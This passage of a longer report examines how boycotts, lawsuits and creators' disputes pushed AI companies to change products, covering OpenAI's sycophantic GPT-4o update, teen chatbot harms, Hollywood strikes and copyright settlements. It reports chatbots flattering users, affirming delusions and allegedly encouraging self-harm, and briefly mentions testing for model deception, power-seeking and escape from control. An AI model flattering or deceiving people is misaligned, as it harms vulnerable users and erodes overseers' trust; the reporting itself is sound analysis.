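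Many people responded by deleting ChatGPT. The app-data firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. The usual daily change was about 9%. New ChatGPT downloads fell 13% that day, while Claude downloads rose 51%, after rising 37% on Friday. Claude reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps.

The boycott campaign QuitGPT grew quickly, but it had begun weeks earlier, partly over a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife to a group supporting Trump. By early March the organisers said that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, a figure that included people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. OpenAI had recently reported about 50 million paying subscribers, so even if all 1.5 million were subscribers who cancelled, it would have lost about 3% of them.

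OpenAI changed its contract within three days. On March 2 Altman said that the company had rushed and that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Under the new wording, the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a further change to the contract before using them. The additions mainly covered surveillance and did much less to address concerns about autonomous weapons.

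It is less clear how long customers stayed away. The largest changes Sensor Tower measured were over a single weekend, and people who deleted the app could have reinstalled it days later. Anthropic said its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, which suggests a longer-lasting gain. But the company had also advertised during the Super Bowl in February and released popular new products, so the dispute can't account for all of the growth.

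These events are fairly good evidence that customers can reward restraint, at least briefly, when two companies publicly make opposite choices and switching takes a few minutes. They are much weaker evidence that customers reward caution about catastrophe. Some people who left were angry about Trump or surveillance, and might have left regardless of what Anthropic did. Autonomous weapons are relevant to human control of AI, but the dispute was about how a customer could use existing models and had little to do with how carefully Anthropic tests new ones.

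The timing is another reason for doubt. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, four days before Claude reached the top of the chart. The commitment was a more direct restraint than a limit on a military contract, yet the company gained customers that week, many of whom had probably never heard of the commitment.

The government was also a customer, and it punished Anthropic for the refusal that consumers admired. A federal judge temporarily blocked the government's measures in late March, but another company deciding whether to refuse a military request would have to weigh a surge in downloads against the loss of federal business and a long court fight.

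### Fast reversals and slower habits

| Case | Time to first change | What changed | Did it last? | Wider change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | 2–3 days after launch | Meta withdrew the demo | Yes | Meta restricted access to Llama, but only for about five months |
| Bing chat | About 10 days after launch | Microsoft limited conversations | Mostly loosened within six weeks | None known |
| Gemini images | About 3 weeks after launch | Google paused images of people | Restored after six months | Promise of better launch processes and testing |
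| Grok images | 9 days after Ofcom contacted X | xAI restricted image editing | Partly | None known; investigators are examining X's risk assessments |
| Tumbler Ridge | Within a week of the press report | OpenAI relaxed its standard for telling police | Hard to check | Stronger response to dangerous users |
| Google Earth feature | 1 day after launch | Google withdrew it | No known return | None known |
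| Instagram photo tool | 4–7 days after launch | Meta withdrew it | No known return | None known |
| OpenAI's Pentagon contract | 3 days after the announcement | OpenAI added limits on surveillance | Hard to check | None known |

The companies moved fast, and most of their concessions did little harm to their business. They could switch off a feature or add a paragraph to a contract and keep selling the underlying model. This fits Pi and colleagues' finding that complainants do better when the other side has little to lose.

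Companies more rarely changed how they decide what to release. Meta restricted access to Llama for a few months. Pichai promised a better launch process, and OpenAI later made a similar promise after it withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, but promises about internal procedures are hard for outsiders to check.

The same companies have also kept making similar mistakes. Microsoft withdrew an earlier chatbot, Tay, in 2016 after it posted racist messages. Scott has said that the episode pushed the company to solve such problems before trying again, but Bing later drew complaints too. Meta and Google each withdrew another product in July 2026. This is some evidence that a scandal does little to make later launches more careful, but outsiders see only the launches that went ahead. Companies also released far more AI features in 2026 than in 2022, so some would have failed even if managers had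 become stricter.

Fast reversals might even encourage companies to test less, because a company that can easily withdraw a feature days after launch has less reason to spend months testing it first. Microsoft openly defended learning from the public's experience with Bing. That approach can work for a rude chatbot, but it would be disastrous for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, since that person would still have the knowledge after the model was withdrawn.

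Tumbler Ridge is the best example of how changes made after public backlash could also help prevent catastrophe. To stop a user from planning either a shooting or an attack with a pathogen, a company needs software that flags worrying conversations, staff who can judge them, a way to recognise banned users who return, and someone to call at the police. OpenAI's software had flagged the attacker's account, but the company failed at the last step when it decided not to tell anyone. Public anger led it to lower its threshold for calling the police, which could matter a great deal if the next user is planning to kill thousands.

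The change at OpenAI probably slightly reduced the risk of catastrophic misuse, mainly by people who reveal what they intend to do. People who describe violent fantasies to a chatbot are easier to spot than a trained biologist who asks a series of technical questions and never mentions a target. Reviewers who must refer more cases may also have less time for the subtle ones, and people with something to hide can switch to an open model on their own computers, where nobody monitors them. Monitoring users also does not address the risk of a model escaping its developer's control.

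## Case histories: chatbots, teenagers and emotional attachment

In 2023 Bing's users pressed Microsoft to allow longer conversations with its chatbot. By 2025 some people treated a chatbot as a friend, therapist or romantic partner, and they fought much harder to keep it. Parents whose children had died or come to harm after confiding in chatbots wanted companies to make the products less engaging or keep children away from them. Both groups put pressure on OpenAI over the same model, GPT-4o.

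### The flattering update of April 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, a summary of reporting by the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*, the company saw the model as a source of growth in ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI had trained updates on users' choices between millions of pairs of slightly different answers. Under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, it judged success mainly by how many people came back each day and week.

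On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. When one user asked whether they were among the smartest and kindest people ever to live, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to it than they realised. Users, AI experts and former executives voiced concern, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

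The software developer Simon Willison criticised OpenAI's short first public explanation as "relatively thin". He welcomed the longer one that followed on May 2, comparing it to the reports engineers write after an outage (Willison, 2025). In it, OpenAI said the thumbs-up data and several other changes had each looked good alone but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

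Before release, the update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update. Its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, even though it had researchers working on emotional reliance.

The *New York Times* account is less flattering to OpenAI. According to The Decoder, an internal team warned about the update's sycophancy, and managers overrode the warning because they cared more about engagement. OpenAI says sycophancy wasn't explicitly flagged in its hands-on testing. Both can be true if the warning came from elsewhere in the company. If OpenAI missed the problem, it needed a better test, but if managers knew and went ahead, a better test would help only if a bad result could stop a launch.

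OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let hallucination, deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when trials with users looked good. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests mainly to track progress.

### Removal, return and retirement

The restored version of GPT-4o was still sycophantic, though less so. On August 7, 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. OpenAI said GPT-5 gave poor responses in mental health emergencies over 25% less often than GPT-4o.

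It isn't clear that OpenAI removed GPT-4o for safety. The Decoder notes that the removal followed public reports of psychotic episodes among users, and OpenAI had acknowledged days earlier that the model sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. But Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, mentions a different aim, which was to spare users from choosing among a confusing list of models.

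Many customers were furious. Some relied on GPT-4o for creative work or role-play and found GPT-5 colder. On August 8, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers, and by August 12 every paying user had it by default. OpenAI took one day to reverse the removal, whereas in April it had taken about three days after the full release to start undoing the flattering update.

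User anger had therefore led OpenAI to withdraw one hazardous update and later to restore a hazardous model. The restored GPT-4o didn't include the April update, but OpenAI's own figures soon suggested that it was riskier than its replacement. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians compared GPT-4o with an updated GPT-5 on difficult conversations. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable answers on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. In a public question session the same month, Altman said that GPT-4o had harmed some users and that others loved it, and he promised that paying adults would keep access to it.

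OpenAI also tried to satisfy both groups. It began sending sensitive conversations to safer models, whichever model the user had chosen, so that subscribers could keep GPT-4o for everything else. This probably prevented some harm, but it works only when software detects that someone is in distress, which OpenAI says is hard.

In late January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13 because only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That share probably understates attachment to the model, because it seems to count all users, while OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying users. The Decoder estimates that 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. One of them, Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide and that getting rid of it was "evil".

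The *Wall Street Journal* reported another reason for the retirement. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm. Shortly before the retirement, a California judge decided to combine 13 lawsuits against OpenAI over suicides, attempted suicides, mental breakdowns and at least one killing.

More than 20,000 people signed petitions, but this time OpenAI didn't give in. Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model* reports that some users called for the company to make the model open-source. If it had, people could have run GPT-4o on their own computers, and OpenAI could not have redirected distressed users or withdrawn the model again.

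GPT-4o's retirement fits Baron and Diermeier's bargaining model. By February, keeping the model meant more legal risk, and losing its remaining fans would hurt OpenAI less. OpenAI had also made the loss easier for them to accept by releasing GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT is. It says the August protest directly shaped both models.

This case matters for catastrophic risk because customers got OpenAI to reverse its withdrawal of GPT-4o within a day, and withdrawal is a company's last resort if it finds out after release that a model is dangerous. OpenAI would presumably resist harder if it thought a model could help kill thousands of people. But evidence of danger is often disputed when a company has to act, as it was with GPT-4o, and customers who love a product will tend to favour the reassuring interpretation.

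### What families and regulators got

Subscribers could immediately threaten to cancel, whereas families had to go through courts and regulators, which took months or years. However, companies often made changes before any ruling.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. They claim that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach" for their son, while OpenAI denies that its product was responsible for his death (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI admitted that its systems had sometimes failed to behave as intended in sensitive situations and said it would strengthen its safeguards in long conversations. It introduced parental controls the next month, and by January 2026 it was using software in most markets to predict whether a user is under 18.

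The order of events suggests that the suit sped up these changes, but the suit can't explain all of OpenAI's work on distressed users. The company had promised to handle high-stakes personal questions more carefully before it was sued.

The protections for teenagers also have gaps. heise online's *Youth protection* points out that the parental mode does nothing for a teenager who isn't logged in or lies about their age. Age prediction could catch some of those who lie. OpenAI says this safeguard also supports a version of ChatGPT that gives adults more freedom.

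Meta came under pressure after Reuters obtained internal guidelines that suggested its chatbot could have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta said the examples were wrong and that it had removed them. It also responded by planning parental controls, which *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes. The controls, planned for early 2026 in four countries, would let parents stop their children from talking to AI characters, block particular characters and see summaries of the topics their children discussed.

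Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented or imitated characters, made the largest concession. On October 29, 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by November 25, and that until then it would limit them to two hours a day at first and less as the date approached. Before the announcement, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III had died by suicide minutes after talking to one of the company's chatbots. Two Texas families had also alleged in a lawsuit that a chatbot encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on screen time.

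Character.AI said that questions from regulators were part of the reason. The US Federal Trade Commission was then examining seven companies' chatbots, including Character.AI's. The lawsuits were probably another reason. Character.AI and Google, whose former engineers had founded Character.AI, settled with families in January 2026.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said it left in place the features that make people emotionally dependent, which affect adults too. Kentucky's Attorney General made a related complaint in a lawsuit, noting that teenagers could still use other parts of the service, including a new feature for setting up scenarios between chatbots, some of which were allegedly explicit or romantic.

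Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Drawing on the company's own filings, Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that legal costs contributed, but that the business was unsustainable even without them. The chatbots cost a lot to run and brought in little revenue.

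The product is likely to survive. On December 2 Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a firm called Smirks and Pangs had won the platform and its AI models with a bid of over $32 million. Investors had valued the company at $1 billion in 2023. Disney, which once demanded that the company stop using its characters, is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. A court was due to consider both deals on December 7 and 8.

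Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for the sale, and that the standard contract offered to bidders in November included none of them. Character.AI now says the buyer will not receive accounts or data belonging to users under 18. That may be a response to the states, but the new owner will still receive adults' chat histories.

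Anthropic chose to exclude children altogether. In a December 2025 post, it says that users of its Claude app must be at least 18 because younger people face a higher risk of harm from chatbots. At first the company relied mostly on people to state their age honestly. By May 2026 it was asking users who seemed to be under 18 to prove their age through an outside firm, Yoti, with a selfie or an identity document. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti tells the company only whether the person passed. In some US states, Anthropic also uses ages that new laws require app stores to share.

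Anthropic's age restriction is weaker evidence of backlash than Character.AI's ban. The rule came before the stricter checks, and Anthropic gave up little by adopting it, because relatively few teenagers report using Claude directly, according to Common Sense Media. Character.AI gave up much more because it was popular with children.

### Did any of this help against catastrophe?

Before the flattering update, OpenAI already ran dangerous-capability tests on its most advanced models. Its review of ordinary behaviour was less formal. When it promised to let bad behaviour block a launch "like we do other safety risks", it was mostly extending its existing approach to severe risks to everyday ones. The tests for weapons risks didn't get stricter as a result.

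Deception is the important exception, because a model that deceives users might also deceive its overseers. OpenAI's promise to treat deception as grounds for blocking a launch is the best evidence in these cases that anger over an everyday harm improved catastrophic-risk practice. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a bad result has ever delayed a model's release.

Standard sycophancy tests often missed the deception in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so they are not a good substitute for deception tests. A model could pass a company's new sycophancy tests and still be deceptive.

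In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the tests it runs before every release. The table compares the August version of ChatGPT's default model with the October update, using figures from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). Each row except the last gives the share of answers that another AI model graded as complying with OpenAI's policies. The last row gives the share of factual questions answered correctly.

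| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Delusions, psychosis and mania (new) | 0.273 | 0.926 |
| Instructions for self-harm | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 0.782 | 0.834 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |
| Factual accuracy | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The model improved most on the new tests, partly because OpenAI had built them from cases that its existing models handled badly. The other safety scores had less room to rise. Most rose a little, but the model became no better at handling extremism or getting facts right. If training a model to treat distressed people well made it much safer or more honest in general, these other scores should have risen more. OpenAI may have changed other things in the same update, so even the small gains might have a different cause. None of these tests covers help with biological weapons or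 escape from human control.

OpenAI may have learned something more useful about measuring rare failures. It estimates that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. That would be about a million people a week, based on Willison's figure of 700 million weekly users in August 2025. Yet they would barely affect the results of a trial that measures whether the average user likes a new model, like the one OpenAI ran in April. The company therefore writes deliberately difficult test conversations instead of relying only on ordinary use.

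People who test for catastrophic risks have a similar problem, because one conversation in many millions might help somebody make a pathogen. But OpenAI was already hiring outsiders to attack its advanced models before the flattery scandal, so mental health testers may have learned more from catastrophic risk testers than the other way round.

Anthropic's testing is better evidence that the two kinds of work share tools. To measure sycophancy, the company has one Claude model play out a worrying scenario over dozens of exchanges with the model under test, and a second model grades the result. It publicly released a version of this tool, Petri, in 2025. Petri also tests for deception and attempts to gain power, so improving it for one purpose can serve the others. In the two-task illustration, k would be negative for this work. However, public anger in 2025 can't explain why Anthropic started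 testing Claude for sycophancy, because the company began doing so in 2022, before it had released a product.

Training a model to behave better in one area can also improve its behaviour in others. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7, a 2026 model, with new data on relationship guidance, and it was sycophantic in conversations about relationships half as often as the previous version. Anthropic found that it was also less sycophantic on other subjects. This would matter much more for catastrophic risk if the same training also made a model more honest about its own mistakes, but better personal advice doesn't show that it does.

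Written rules against manipulation have a mixed record. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the April update. No release test measured whether the model followed this rule, so the rule didn't prevent the launch. In October 2025 OpenAI made the rules more explicit, saying that its models should support users' relationships with other people and avoid affirming baseless beliefs that may be linked to distress. A model that follows these rules could less easily isolate a person and make them dependent on it. Some companies' safety frameworks also cover manipulation, but on a larger scale, such as changing the beliefs of great numbers of people.

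Identity checks might help prevent misuse. In June 2026 Anthropic revised its privacy policy to let it ask consumers to verify their age or identity. Techzine (2026) speculated that the motive was unrelated to children. The US government had just blocked foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company might need to know who its users were to offer those models to them again. Anthropic said only that the checks would help keep its services safe and secure. If Techzine is right, a company can use much the same system to keep a 15-year-old out of a chatbot and to keep unidentified people away from a model with dangerous abilities.

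### Did it take effort away?

OpenAI's documents show that its safety work broadened. In May 2025 the company said that personal advice hadn't been a primary focus and would now be "a more meaningful part of our safety work". By October more than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers, grading responses and advising on its approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses.

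The clinicians were outside experts who wouldn't otherwise have been testing for weapons risks, but OpenAI's own researchers had to turn the clinicians' advice into tests and training. In its accounts of this work, OpenAI gives no budgets or staff numbers and doesn't mention moving anyone from catastrophic-risk work. A company has little reason to publicise such a move, so the omission is only weak evidence that nobody was moved.

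Anthropic's structure could lead to either carry-over or crowding out, because its Safeguards team both leads the work on users' well-being and enforces the whole of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026). That policy covers everything from chatbots for children to dangerous misuse. Which effect is larger depends on whether the team grew along with its duties, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it did in its descriptions of the work.

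One small, direct sign that the dispute took up leaders' attention came in October 2025, when Altman answered questions on a livestream. Questions about GPT-4o far outnumbered the others, and he said, "Wow, we have a lot of 4o questions." But this is only one event, and the audience might not have asked about bioweapons even if GPT-4o had never existed.

Crowding out could also happen more subtly, if "safety" came to mean age checks. Four companies facing different complaints ended up controlling children's access: OpenAI predicts users' ages, Meta lets parents block characters, Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors, and Anthropic disables minors' accounts. These measures can protect children, but they do little to change how the underlying models behave. Jain argues in Bloomberg Law's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* that Character.AI's ban "doesn't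 change any of the incentives to design these products differently."

OpenAI is a partial exception, because it retrained its default model as well as sorting users by age. No document shows that any of the four companies dropped a test for catastrophic risk because it had added an age check. The greater danger is that politicians and the public will accept age checks as enough, which would be an example of the single action bias Weber describes.

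Customers' taste for agreeable chatbots may be a bigger obstacle than competition for staff. In one test, Anthropic had its models continue real conversations in which an older Claude might have been sycophantic. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected course in 37% of them, and Claude Opus 4.5, a more capable model, in only 10%. Anthropic had trained Haiku to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and reduced it in Opus. It made this change before launch, without needing a petition from users. Opus 4.5 still did much better than its predecessor on Anthropic's main sycophancy test, so the company gave up only part of its progress against sycophancy to make the model friendlier.

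## Case histories: artists, authors and performers

Parents who blamed a chatbot for harming their child had to prove that its maker was responsible. Writers, artists and performers often have a simpler claim. The owner of a book or a famous voice can already sell it, so using it without permission can be illegal even if nobody gets hurt.

Creators object most to AI developers training models on huge quantities of text, pictures and recordings, which the developers have often copied without asking or paying. Creators also object to imitation, such as a picture in a living illustrator's style or a song in a singer's voice. Copyright protects a particular work but not its style. The right of publicity, which comes mostly from state law, lets people control the commercial use of their identity, including their voice and face. In 1988, for example, an appeals court ruled that the singer Bette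 Midler could sue Ford for using an impersonator in an advertisement.

Creators with a union can also stop work. Pi and colleagues note that unions and professional associations often contest AI before it harms their members, which few other groups of complainants do.

### The Hollywood strikes of 2023

The Writers Guild of America was on strike against the Hollywood studios from May 2 to September 27, 2023, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, from July 14 to November 9. Both unions wanted better pay, but AI became one of the hardest issues to settle. SAG-AFTRA accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors for one day's pay and reuse the scans forever, which the studios denied.

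Under the writers' new contract, AI-generated text doesn't count as literary material, so a studio can't have a chatbot write a first draft and then pay a writer less to revise it. Studios must tell writers when material they give them is AI-generated, and they can't require writers to use AI.

Under the actors' contract, a studio must get a performer's consent before making or using a digital replica, and must give a reasonably specific description of how it will use the replica. If the studio scans an actor for a film and then uses the replica in the actor's place, it must generally pay for the days the actor would have worked. A studio that wants to use a wholly artificial performer in a human role must notify the union and bargain over it.

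These were real gains against a harm that had mostly not happened yet. The unions won them because they could shut down production, whereas the people who signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in AI training had no similar power. But the contracts bind only the studios, which are customers of the AI companies. They also didn't settle whether AI can be trained on members' work. The Writers Guild only reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts is illegal.

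### The "Sky" voice, May 2024

On May 13, 2024, OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o speaking in a voice called Sky. Many listeners thought it sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Sam Altman encouraged the comparison by posting the single word "her". OpenAI withdrew the voice within a week.

Johansson then said that Altman had asked her to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, that she had refused, and that he had contacted her agent again two days before the demonstration. Her lawyers had written to OpenAI asking how it made the voice. OpenAI said Sky belonged to another actress, whom it had hired before approaching Johansson, and the *Washington Post* reviewed records that supported this. Johansson never had to test her claim in court. OpenAI had four other voices to offer, so it lost little by dropping Sky.

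In the week of the demonstration, Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI disbanded the team. On May 28 the company announced a new board safety committee. This was more likely a response to Leike and other departing staff than to Johansson. Her complaint was about one voice, and OpenAI could satisfy it without changing how it tested or released its models.

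### The authors' case against Anthropic

In August 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copying their books. Anthropic relied on fair use, the rule in American copyright law that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the work. They tend to favour a "transformative" use, one that makes something new instead of replacing the original.

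Judge William Alsup ruled on June 23, 2025, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). He treated three kinds of copying separately:

| What Anthropic did | Ruling | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models on books | Lawful | The models learned from books to write new text, and no copies of the authors' books reached users |
| Bought printed books, scanned them and destroyed the originals | Lawful | Each scan replaced a copy that Anthropic had paid for |
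| Downloaded over seven million pirated books for a permanent library | Unlawful | The downloads replaced books it could have bought, and it kept them even if it never used them for training |

Alsup compared training to a person reading great books and then writing in a blend of their styles. He reasoned that authors can charge for a copy of a book but not for each time a reader draws on it.

The ruling left Anthropic facing a trial in December 2025 over the pirated copies, with potential damages in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It settled in September for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book. The settlement covers far fewer than seven million books. Publishers Weekly explains that this is partly because many files were duplicates or weren't books, and publishers had never registered many other titles with the Copyright Office.

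Lieff Cabraser, a law firm representing the authors, says in *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025) that Anthropic also agreed to destroy the files it had downloaded from two pirate libraries, and certified that it hadn't used them in any commercial model. The deal gives Anthropic no licence for future training. Authors can still sue if Claude's answers infringe their copyright, as the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) notes.

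A new judge gave the settlement final approval on July 20, 2026, and awarded the lawyers $101 million of the $187.5 million they had asked for (Reuters, *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit*, 2026). By then, authors and publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered (AP, 2026). Some others opted out and are suing separately.

Anthropic's copyright settlement is the largest known in American history, but the law professor James Grimmelmann told Fortune (2025) that it was "modest" and not big enough to threaten the company's competitive position. It punishes piracy much more than training. Anthropic had already turned to a legal alternative in 2024, when it began buying millions of printed books, many of them used. An author earns nothing from the sale of a used book, so under Alsup's ruling a company can lawfully train on a book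 without paying its author.

One part of the ruling could slightly reduce catastrophic risk. Alsup stressed that Anthropic had put software between the model and its users to filter out copied text, and he said the authors would have a different case if infringing answers had reached users. This gives companies a legal reason to build output filters, which could also catch dangerous instructions. It also gives them a reason to be wary of releasing open models, because users can remove the filters. But Anthropic already had its filters, so at most the ruling gives it another reason to keep them.

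### Sora 2, from opt-out to opt-in

On September 30, 2025, OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2 and an app for sharing the videos. The app required a living person's consent before others could put that person's likeness in a video, but it let users generate copyrighted characters unless the owner opted out. The app soon filled with famous cartoon characters.

Film studios and talent agencies objected, and on October 3 Altman promised to give rights holders more detailed control, similar to the opt-in rule for likenesses. He also said OpenAI wanted to share revenue with those who took part. Later that month, after users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his consent, OpenAI strengthened its protections for likenesses and issued a joint statement with Cranston, SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies.

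In December, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The companies expected fans to start making videos with the characters in early 2026. On March 24, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora, and VentureBeat cited a report that the Disney deal was off. The app closed on April 26, and the service for outside developers was due to end on September 24, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

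Sora had alarmed Hollywood, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026), but there is little evidence that creators' complaints led OpenAI to shut it down. A spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited the company's focus and growing demand for computing power. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) adds that OpenAI was concentrating on business products because of competition from Anthropic and Google. The timing also fits a commercial explanation better, because OpenAI had made its concession to rights holders almost six months earlier and had since signed up one of the largest.

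Closing Sora also freed processors for other work. If OpenAI used them to train more capable models, closing a product that creators disliked could have led to more dangerous models sooner.

Sora may yet return, according to The Information's October 2026 article *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora*. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a Chinese summary of that article, OpenAI was negotiating to hand Sora to a start-up that makes tools for professional film-makers and was co-founded by the Hollywood producer Jeffrey Katzenberg. The two sides hadn't agreed on terms.

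### Rulings and licences in 2026

No American appeals court has yet decided whether companies may train a chatbot on copyrighted work without permission. Anthropic says Alsup's ruling "remains the law today", but EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* describes that ruling and a June 2025 ruling for Meta as specific to the facts of each case. The judge in Meta's case thought training would often be unlawful, because large numbers of AI-written books could shrink the market for books written by people. Meta won because the authors who sued it offered too little evidence of this.

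The first appeals court ruling on AI training, on September 29, 2026, went against the developer. Ross Intelligence had used summaries of court opinions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, to train a competing search engine. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court found 2,243 of the summaries original enough for copyright and held that Ross's use of them wasn't fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision as a disservice to fair use.

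The ruling has limited relevance to chatbots. The judges called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case" (Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*), and Ross's tool found existing opinions instead of writing new text. Ross had closed its service in 2021 because of the cost of the lawsuit, five years before it lost the appeal (Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026)). Litigation can therefore put a small company out of business well before a court decides the case, while Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion and stay in business.

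A larger test is under way in New York, where one judge is handling about a dozen combined cases against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked him in September to rule on fair use without a trial, and that he accepted 56 briefs from outsiders in November. The US government sided with the companies, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*.

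*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers waiting for this ruling claim rights in 10.8 million works. At the rate Anthropic paid per book, payment for all of them would total about $32 billion, though many might not qualify or might be worth much less than a book.

Some music companies have chosen to license instead. In late 2025 Universal settled with the song generator Udio, and Warner settled with both Udio and its competitor Suno, with licensed services planned for 2026. A record company's licence doesn't satisfy every musician. In November 2026 the Chicks and other artists joined the singer Jason Isbell's class action against Suno, according to *Creative & media* from the news digest AIAIAI.FYI. Their claims rely on publicity rights and an Illinois biometric privacy law rather than copyright, so they may win even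 if courts decide that training is fair use.

### Permission and payment, but not safer models

Creators have done better than most groups that complain about AI. Actors gained control over their digital replicas, some authors got $3,000 a book, and studios got OpenAI to ask before using their characters. Each concession involved something creators own or can withhold. None of them gives a company a reason to test whether its model could help someone make a pathogen, and no company is known to have changed its dangerous-capability tests or its safety framework because of a dispute with creators.

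Copyright disputes also show little sign of crowding out safety work inside the companies. They mainly occupy lawyers and licensing staff, who don't test models for weapons risks, so k in the two-task illustration is probably close to zero for this pair of tasks. The $1.5 billion could have paid for a great deal of safety research, but Anthropic might equally have spent it on computing power.

Creators may influence catastrophic risk more through politics. Performers supported California's safety bill SB 1047, and musicians helped defeat a 2025 US Senate proposal to block state AI laws.

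### Did lawsuits make companies more secretive?

Creators' lawsuits could also have made catastrophic risks harder to study. A company that publishes a list of its training data gives copyright owners evidence to use against it, but outside safety researchers need some of the same information. If a model was trained on the questions in a safety test, its score may reflect only memorized answers. Some developers also remove dangerous biology texts before training, and outsiders can't check how well this works without knowing what remains.

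The image dataset LAION-5B is an example of this conflict. Its makers published an index of billions of images, which developers used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Artists searched the index, found their own work and sued in January 2023. That December, Stanford researchers used the same index to identify more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse. Both discoveries would have been harder if the dataset had been secret.

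Meta became less open about its training data around the time authors began to sue. In February 2023 it named Books3, a collection of pirated books, among the training data for its first Llama model. Authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta that July. Later the same month Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit came less than two weeks before the release, so it probably didn't cause the change by itself, but Meta may have expected to be sued.

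Internal messages are stronger evidence of Meta's motives. Court filings made public in early 2025 show that a manager proposed not disclosing that Meta had trained on LibGen, a pirate library Anthropic had also used. Staff also worried that press coverage of the pirated data would weaken Meta's position with regulators. So at least one large developer considered hiding a data source to avoid legal and political trouble.

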